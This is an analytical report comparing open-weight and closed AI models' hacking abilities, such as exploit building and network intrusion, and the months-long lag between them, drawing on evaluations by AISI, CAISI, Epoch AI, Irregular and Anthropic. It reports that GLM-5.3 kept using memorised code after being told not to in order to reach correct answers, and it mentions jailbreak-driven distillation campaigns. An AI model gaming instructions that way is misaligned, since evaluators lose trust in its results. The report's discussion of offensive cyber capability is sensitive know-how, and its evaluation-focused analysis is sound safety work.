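UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One completion reasonably supports that claim, but not any claim about how often such attacks would succeed.

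Closed models had meanwhile moved well beyond a first completion. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing the attack in AISI's results. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* shows a similar jump on the organization's hacking index, with Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend, at a level that open-weight models had not yet reached.

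### Hacking ability and general ability

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability are more common than estimates for hacking, but they are a poor substitute. CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about which lag is longer. CAISI's matches put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general ability and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's figures are about four months for general ability and, from Barry, 6 to 7 months for hacking.

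Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found almost no gap on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, where GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a public set of school mathematics problems, the two models scored 98.6% and 97.1%, respectively. An index with many tests like these would show a short lag because the leading models all score near the top.

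On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, although it matched that model on hacking. PortBench requires models to rewrite a program in another programming language and then pass hidden checks. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. Including PortBench probably lengthens the general lag that CAISI finds.

Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag also depends on its rule for deciding when open models have caught up. Its stricter rule, which compares central estimates, gives six months, close to Barry's figure for hacking. The general and hacking figures also cover different periods. The general average ends in May, while the hacking estimate is for GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai planned to release at the end of August.

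AISI had already found that the general lag depends on the kind of task. In its trends report, it calculated a lag of four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and up to eight months on tests of task length by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI suggests that companies trailing the frontier may put more effort into popular benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more than closed ones with long tasks. Struggling with long tasks would also explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range.

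### Tests from the autumn of 2026

The security company Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios based on real incidents. In each, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

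Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The lag from then to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights is eight or nine months. That is an upper limit, because GLM-5.3 may be closer in ability to one of the closed models that followed GPT-5.2. As with Kimi K3, completing a scenario at least once is weak evidence of reliability.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memory would not give it this advantage with unfamiliar software, so the score may overstate its ability to find new flaws. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so this makes the measured lag too short only if open-weight models rely on memory more than closed ones do.

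In November, Wired reported that the evaluation company Vals had compared models in two simulated environments. In one, models had to break into a company network through a public website. In the harder one, they had to get into one company's network and use it to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners, met about 81% of the objectives, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%.

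According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, these percentages are averages over both scenarios. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68%). If Vals gave both scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek's model must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, scoring about 78% to OpenAI's 75%. The two models were therefore roughly equal at breaking into a single company, but OpenAI's was clearly better when it had to move on to a second. This resembles AISI's finding that open-weight models fall behind as an attack gets longer, although two scenarios are not much evidence.

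The Vals result can't be converted into a lag in months because it compares models available at the same time. Finding the lag would require the score of an older closed model on the same networks. In the same test, an attempt with OpenAI's model cost at least five times as much as one with DeepSeek's ($17 to $46, compared with $2 to $3).

An open-weight model came first in one test of finding flaws in websites. A Security, an Israeli company, tested seven models on web applications it built for the purpose, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and the closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each test environment had 14 flaws, so these scores correspond to finding 13 and 12 of them. The other closed models, from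 OpenAI and xAI, did worse.

The lag may still exist despite this result. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test left out Anthropic's Claude models, and the OpenAI model that the magazine names is GPT-5.6 Sol, not the newer GPT-6. A Security also ran every model inside its own system of four cooperating agents and gave them leads to follow, which left the models less planning to do than if they had to find their own way through a network.

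A model's hacking performance can depend heavily on its harness, the software around it. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, try to break into a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end unaided, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The model in 15th place matched Mythos when Booz Allen gave it a harness for attacks. Lags measured with simple harnesses may therefore overstate the lag for attackers who have better ones, unless those harnesses help closed models just as much.

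### Estimates side by side

The National Cyber Security Centre estimates that the lag is four to six months, but it is unclear which models and tests that figure is based on. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the lag has shortened since AISI's study in July.

The table lists the results by the ability they measure. The lags for Kimi K3, and the limits for V4-Pro on the range and for GLM-5.3 in Irregular's scenarios, were calculated from release dates. The evaluators did not publish them as lags.

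| Evaluator | Date of result | Test | Open-weight model | Closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Internal hacking tests | Models from January–September 2025 | Not named | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2026 | 291 tasks, by time horizon | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
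| CAISI | July 2026 | Combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | 2026 | Hacking index, mostly exploits | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier at the same score | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | The Last Ones, average progress | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | The Last Ones, average progress | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
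| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | The Last Ones, first completion | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | 3–4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | The Last Ones, 6–7 completions in ten | Kimi K3 | Not yet matched | Unknown |
| Irregular, in Help Net Security | October 2026 | 13 network scenarios, at least one completion | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 or later | At most 8–9 months |
| Vals, in Mediafax | November 2026 | Two simulated environments | DeepSeek | No older closed model to compare | Unknown |
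| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, daily average | Best available each day | Closed frontier, counting statistical ties | 4 months |

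## Exploit development from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Average scores do not show how long a particular skill remains exclusive to closed models. The best-documented example is building sophisticated end-to-end exploits, an ability Anthropic announced for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By the end of August, a little under five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability. In Anthropic's tests, the two models did almost equally well at exploiting known flaws in one part of the Chrome browser. The evidence that they match on other targets is weaker, and newer closed models were clearly ahead at carrying out whole attacks.

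### The dates from April to October 2026

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April. The waiting time started no later than that, because Anthropic's own staff must have used the model before it was announced. If they had it from early February, for example, the waiting time would be about two months longer.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. Both models have the same 700-billion-parameter base, and Z.ai credits the whole improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. During the two-week delay, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

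The delay put the release of the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published them only after the two weeks of safety evaluation, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* places the delayed launch in August. The release was therefore probably on 28 August, the date used in the table, and no later than 31 August.

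| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | Months since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 129 | 4.2 |
| Z.ai releases the weights | 28 August | 143 | 4.7 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment | 17 September | 163 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic publishes its comparison with Mythos Preview | 29 September | 175 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI publishes its Firefox experiment | 30 October | 206 | 6.8 |

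Counted to the release of the weights, the waiting time is 143 days.

The last three rows cover outside tests of GLM-5.3. CAISI's results came out 20 days after the weights, Anthropic's 32 days after and Epoch AI's 63 days after. A defender who waited for these results would have started work when criminals could already download the model. The announcement on 14 August gave two weeks' notice of this particular model, but anyone who saw it had to rely on Z.ai's own scores.

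### Forecasts of when a match would come

Fasano and colleagues write that the pace of AI progress had already suggested to Anthropic in April that the skill would "eventually proliferate to many other models". Anthropic was correct that the skill would spread, and it restricted access in response. But "eventually" could mean one year or five, so hospitals and software companies could not use the prediction to decide how quickly to replace old systems.

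Counted from 7 April, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months would have put the release between 7 August and 7 November, and the weights came out three weeks into that period. The range of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for the 2025 models would have put the release no earlier than 7 October, almost six weeks after it happened.

AISI had warned that its July result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. AISI did not forecast a long wait, so an early match does not refute its result. The arrival of one capability on time is little evidence that the next will also arrive on time.

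The most useful forecast was probably Z.ai's own plan. In June, the company planned to release an open model rivaling Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, according to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model*, a summary of an Axios article. If Z.ai's scores are accurate, GLM-5.3 met part of that goal four months early. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits.

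A developer knows what it is training and when it hopes to finish, information that an average of past lags doesn't include. However, announcements and press reports use "rivals" loosely. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 in June as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working through tasks with tools. Two weeks later, CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an older model than either. A planner can take a developer's schedule seriously but wait for tests of the finished model before judging its ability.

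### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

Anthropic's main comparison used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 post-2023 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model is given each flaw and has to build an exploit for it, so the benchmark does not test whether the model can find the flaw itself.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built an end-to-end exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). If the two models were equally good, a difference of six or more successful attempts would occur by chance in over half of such comparisons. The true difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's.

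Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats all 410 attempts as independent. There were apparently ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, and a model that exploits a flaw once is likely to do so again. GLM-5.3 could have reached fifty successes by exploiting five flaws every time and the other 36 never. If it had the same 12% chance on every flaw, it would have exploited about 30 of them at least once. The totals alone are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth, or whether the two models succeeded on the same flaws. The difference matters a lot to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw.

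Anthropic's internal benchmark was harder. A success meant taking full control of what the target program did next, and GLM-5.3 managed this on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview managed 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With so few successes, the two models could be equally good at these tasks, or Mythos Preview could be twice as good.

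GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not complete a single task on this benchmark, and Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. If GLM-5.3 and those four models were equally able, one model would get all four successes less than 1% of the time. GLM-5.3 therefore probably had an ability that the other four lacked or barely had. GLM-5.2 had matched the closed model Opus 4.6 in June, so GLM-5.3's gain was more than a small improvement on a skill that open-weight models already had.

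Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and software for internet-facing devices. These results show that the ability extends beyond the benchmark, but they do not give a success rate, and skilled people were involved.

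A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two Chrome flaws that were already public into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. Many more people can afford exploit development at that price, but the 20 minutes may have required expertise that a novice lacks.

### How far to trust Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company was also considering a stock market listing and calling for regulation at the time. A finding that a free Chinese model is dangerous could support rules that hurt a rival. OpenAI had a similar interest when its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills.

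Anthropic's interests could have biased the comparison in either direction. By reporting 50 against 56, it told its customers that a downloadable model had nearly caught up with one it considered too dangerous to sell. If Anthropic had only wanted to look good, it would have preferred a wider gap.

Because ExploitBench and GLM-5.3's weights are public, another laboratory could repeat GLM-5.3's 410 attempts and see whether about 50 succeed. It would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the test in which Mythos Preview had 56 successes. If Anthropic drew out less of Mythos Preview's ability than it could have, the models would look closer than they are.

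Memorisation may also have inflated the scores, because the models' training data could have included flaws from 2024 or 2025 and their fixes. Irregular's tests suggest that instructions would not stop a model from using memorised answers. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code after Irregular told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Mythos Preview may have had the same advantage. The previously unknown browser flaws are better evidence because no training text could have contained the answers.

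### Why July's ExploitBench scores cannot be added to September's

UK AISI and CAISI had used the same benchmark in July when they tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%. Comparing those scores with GLM-5.3's 12% in September would suggest that GLM-5.3 is half as good as GLM-5.2, which contradicts every other test of the two models.

Anthropic counted only finished exploits, whereas ExploitBench divides an exploit into stages, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% without reaching the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, so the July percentages must include credit for partial progress.

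UK AISI and CAISI also counted how often models reached the last stage, but those figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's either. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of 41 flaws (49%), whereas Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of Anthropic's attempts. Some of that difference may come from newer and stronger closed models, and some from the time and tools the models were given or from what counted as a finished exploit. Dividing 49% by GLM-5.3's 12% would suggest that the closed frontier was four times better, but there is no way to tell how much of that ratio came from the models rather than the two set-ups.

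Comparisons within each study avoid this problem. In July, the best closed models finished exploits about half the time, while Kimi K3, which was stronger than GLM-5.2, never did. In September, GLM-5.3 finished them about as often as Mythos Preview. A model with a 12% chance on each flaw would fail on all 41 less than 1% of the time, so GLM-5.3 was very likely better at finishing exploits than Kimi K3, unless Anthropic's conditions were much easier. That explanation is less plausible because Kimi K3 also scored zero on Anthropic's internal benchmark, where it and GLM-5.3 both faced Anthropic's conditions.

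Open-weight models went from finishing no exploits in the July test to matching Mythos Preview on one benchmark about a month after Kimi K3's weights came out. Anyone who had extrapolated from Kimi K3's partial scores would have expected slower progress.

### CAISI's estimate of four months

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 separately and published its results 12 days before Anthropic did. It found that GLM-5.3 was the best at hacking of the open-weight models it had tested, and about four months behind the American frontier. According to IlSoftware.it, CAISI combined four benchmarks into one ability score. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4% of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz.

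CAISI is an agency of the US government, which competes with China in AI, so it is not a disinterested judge of Chinese models. But it had no obvious reason to understate the lag, and its estimate of four months is about what it had found for GLM-5.2. Counting back four months from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the model matched the closed frontier of about late April, whereas GLM-5.2 had matched that of early February, when Opus 4.6 came out. That is a gain of roughly 80 days in the 73 days between the two GLM releases, so Z.ai more or less kept pace with the American companies while they were improving unusually fast.

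CAISI's estimate may not confirm Anthropic's finding, even though late April is after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If CAISI calculated the four months from its straight trend line, GLM-5.3 could match the line's value for April and still be below Mythos Preview, which was far above AISI's trend when it appeared.

Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by 6 to 7 months, based on Epoch AI's hacking index, is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Counting back from the end of August, the estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can nearly tie with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and still rank below it on a broader index if it does worse on most other benchmarks. On this reading, the 143 days are the lag in one skill, and open-weight models had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview's overall hacking ability when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

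### Six Firefox releases and no success on Chrome

Benchmarks use old flaws in isolated pieces of software, but Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on complete browsers in use at the time. They looked at the patch gap, the period when a security fix is public and anyone can study it, but most users do not have it yet.

GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The victim only had to load a web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

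These versions came out after GLM-5.3's weights were released, so the model could not have memorised their fixes. Epoch AI also does not sell a competing model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than ExploitBench that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits for current software.

It is weaker evidence about low-resource criminals, although the researchers designed their set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. The six attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. A criminal group would not need to repeat all of the research, but it would have to do some of the preparation before it could carry out an attack for $1,000.

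The six successes were also not fully independent, because every attack on the most recent versions relied on the same additional, undisclosed flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 might find a replacement, but the experiment ended before anyone could measure how often it would.

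Epoch AI's similar attempts on current releases of the whole Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3-Flash could build a Chrome exploit for $20.40, but the model started from two known flaws and had some human help. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 exploited flaws in V8 dozens of times, but V8 is only one component of Chrome, and breaking it does not necessarily get an attacker past the browser's other defences.

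The failure does not show that Chrome is safe from open-weight models. Ament and colleagues say that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and they mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to release in early November. The failure also does not establish a gap between open and closed models, since a closed model might have failed under the same conditions. The experiment tested what people could do with a downloadable model in autumn 2026. Measuring a lag would also require the date when a closed model could first do the same.

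### Whole attacks and newer closed models

GLM-5.3 was much further from the frontier in carrying out complete operations than in building exploits. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment by the same company, according to The Straits Times. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the leading closed models' results also included 12 out of 12 in another set.

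The scenarios were not identical, so the difference between 23% and 90% is not an exact measure of the gap, but it is too large to be luck. Either Astra was considerably better at whole attacks or GLM-5.3 had much harder scenarios.

It is less clear how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview on such attacks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network, but that is a different test from Irregular's. The evidence that the two models match therefore comes mainly from exploit building, and it does not show that GLM-5.3 can run an intrusion as reliably as Mythos Preview.

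GLM-5.3 was also behind newer closed models at exploit building itself. Z.ai's own ExploitBench results placed it below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Z.ai had a clear incentive to report a better ranking. When the weights came out in August, an open-weight model matched the exploit skills that Mythos Preview had shown in April, at least on the benchmark that Anthropic used. It did not match the higher success rates of Mythos Preview's successors.

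## What makes the lag longer or shorter

Z.ai took less than five months to match Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, without training a new base model. How soon an open-weight developer can match the next advance depends on how much computing power it needs, what it can learn from the leading models' outputs, and which skills it trains. The developer also has to be willing to publish the weights.

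### Cheaper training

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. Developers need less of it each year to reach a given level of ability, as they find better methods and data. This shortens the lag, because a developer with fewer chips than the leader can reach the leader's present level once the compute required has fallen to the amount that developer has.

If the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of g each year, then

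wait in years = ln r / ln g

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. They describe a model's ability C as

C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much ability rises with compute and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They measured k in three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that only wants to keep C constant can therefore divide its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, after a year. The three families gave quite different values of k, so the full range runs from 1 (no fall at all) to 50.

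*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gives a higher figure. For each score on a general index of ability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a third estimate, a best guess of 10x with an interval from 2x to 50x.

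The table shows how long a follower with one tenth of the leader's compute would trail under each estimate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 10 months |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20x | 9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | Just under 7 months |

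Most of these waits are longer than the four to seven months AISI measured for hacking. At 6x a year, a lag that long would mean open-weight developers have between a third and a little over half of the leader's compute. At 60x, they could have as little as 9%. These calculations can't establish how many chips the Chinese companies have, because the estimates describe general ability and the formula ignores training time and any growth in the follower's own compute.

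MIRI's higher figures are less reliable than its median. The results for individual scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced most of the effect. The author removed both and still got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the objection. Progress still looks faster than it was, because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and many do more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't count.

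MIRI's figure may also be higher because its author set out to measure every kind of catching up, including by models that learned from another model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left those models out.

More efficient training methods could lengthen the lag if they work best at large scale, because the companies with the most chips would gain the most from them. Epoch AI describes an experiment that found this pattern for one such improvement, the Transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. The effect on the lag is uncertain because the experiment's runs were far smaller than those behind any current model.

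### Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early and very small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability using about 3% of the training compute.

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on what it calls adversarial distillation. The memorandum describes industrial-scale campaigns, mostly from China, to extract abilities from American models through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating more than 16 million exchanges with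 Claude.

The memorandum also claims that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on select benchmarks. If so, distillation shortens the measured lag more than the real one.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies a similar argument to hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would include much ordinary programming but very little exploit building. A model trained on those answers could do well on general tests but badly on exploits. Kimi K3 fits this description, since it beat several leading American models on general benchmarks but did not finish an exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

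But a model would show the same pattern, distilled or not, if its developer had not trained it to build exploits. Researchers also disputed that Moonshot had distilled the model at all. Michael Kratsios, who signed the April memorandum as director of the White House office, claimed in July that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable, but *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. A commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* said Moonshot was already testing Kimi K3 internally in April or May, too early for it to have learned much from Fable 5.

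The best public evidence for distillation comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests Claude's outputs were in the training data. It doesn't show that they came from Fable, or that Moonshot collected them deliberately, because people post a lot of Claude's answers online.

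*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better overall than Opus 4.6, the model that critics accuse Z.ai of distilling, in ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios required each model to find and exploit real flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered and never published, including one at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 could not have memorised the answers, or copied them from Opus 4.6 if Opus 4.6 did not know them.

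A distilled model can overtake its teacher because imitation is only one stage of training. The developer can then train the model on tasks with checkable results, where the teacher's ability doesn't limit what it learns. If Z.ai did distil Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1's result against it refutes the claim that distilled models are always worse than their teachers. But the comparison covered only ten scenarios, and AISI found GLM-5.1's successor only level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Lebovic also found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1, so the result doesn't show that distillation can take a follower past the frontier.

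Restricting a model's outputs should lengthen the lag somewhat, because a follower that can't copy good answers has to produce its own training data. Blocking only the hacking answers probably lengthens it less, because the follower can still learn general programming and long-range planning from the permitted outputs and then train the hacking skills itself.

Mythos Preview is a rough test of whether restricting access lengthens the lag, because Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders and competitors had few outputs to copy. An open-weight model matched its exploit skills after 4.7 months, well within the range that AISI had measured for models anyone could pay to use. Even so, the restriction may have delayed the match, and Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was released publicly in the same month as Mythos Preview.

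The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The formula for the wait supports treating distillation and chip access together. If the compute needed falls by 6x a year, a follower that goes from a tenth of the leader's compute to a fifth cuts its wait from 15 months to 11. If it falls by 60x a year, the same increase saves only about two months. Limits on chips therefore matter less when catching up is easy, and limits on distillation, if they work, make catching up harder.

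### Training aimed at hacking, and better harnesses

A developer can also use post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage, to add skills to a base model it already has. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Its announcement calls the model's hacking skills "emergent", which suggests they came from training the model to program and Z.ai did not set out to teach them. Z.ai has a reason to prefer this account, since it sounds less alarming. But if it is true, any company that competes to build the best programming model will also produce a better hacking model.

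Post-training shortens the lag and makes it less regular. Hacking suits this training well because a computer can check whether an exploit works. An open-weight developer can therefore be far behind in one skill and catch up in a single release, as happened between June and August 2026.

The harness can make as much difference as the model. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models in the harness sold by their security company, Hacktron. Each model had to find 15 flaws in a small web application. The maintainers had fixed all 15 after the models' training data ended. The researchers also ran two of the closed models in general programming harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table shows some of the results.

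| Model | Harness | Flaws found, of 15 | Score weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Hacktron | 11 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 8 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Hacktron | 7 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Codex | 7 | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | Claude Code | 5 | 43% |

Changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 40 points, twice the difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 in the same harness. An attacker with a free model and a good harness could therefore have done slightly better than one with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Compared with GPT-5.5 in Codex, DeepSeek V4 found one more flaw, and GLM-5.2 found the same number but more serious ones. However, Hacktron profits from the conclusion that harnesses matter, and the test covered finding flaws in one application, not exploiting them.

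Drew Dennison of Semgrep, another security company, reached a similar view from tests of one common type of website flaw. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, he said the biggest differences came from adding a decent harness, not from changing the model. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes an open-weight model that ran on a laptop and, with the right harness, reported about as many problems in two applications as Opus 4.6. The number of reports is weak evidence of how many were serious, or even correct.

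Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that hacking ability is a property of the model and harness together. They built a system around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, several hundred times smaller than GLM-5.3, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the components they had made by hand, the same model found between none and two, depending on how they counted. Much of the expertise was evidently in those components, so the experiment is better evidence of what skilled people can build than of what a small model can do for a novice.

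Riegler and colleagues also discuss AgentFlow, a system that improves harnesses automatically. The same model's success rate on a benchmark of 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in a web browser. This took 192 specialised chips running for a week, which is beyond most low-resource criminals. But a harness is software, so once someone has paid to develop it, others may be able to copy it for free.

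The lag between two complete attack systems can therefore differ from the lag between their models. If defenders and attackers have the same good harness, the closed model's lead returns, as it did in Hacktron's test. If the attackers have a better harness, they can reach a given capability months before any open-weight model matches the closed model in a standard test. This can happen without a new model release, because a better harness also improves models people have already downloaded.

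### Decisions to publish or hold back

When a closed developer holds a model back, the release-date lag gets shorter, but the time open-weight developers need to catch up may not change. Mediafax reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November and offered it only to selected customers. If an open-weight model matched it in March and OpenAI released it to the public in April, the release-date lag would be minus one month, even though catching up had taken four months. As more closed developers restrict their best hacking models, lags based on public releases will increasingly understate how long catching up takes.

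Governments can also restrict access to models. Riegler and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June after CAISI tested the safeguards. Such an order denies defenders the better tools but does not slow a competitor that is already training its own model. Pedhapati and colleagues cite the risk of export controls as one reason for testing open-weight models, so restrictions may also increase demand for them.

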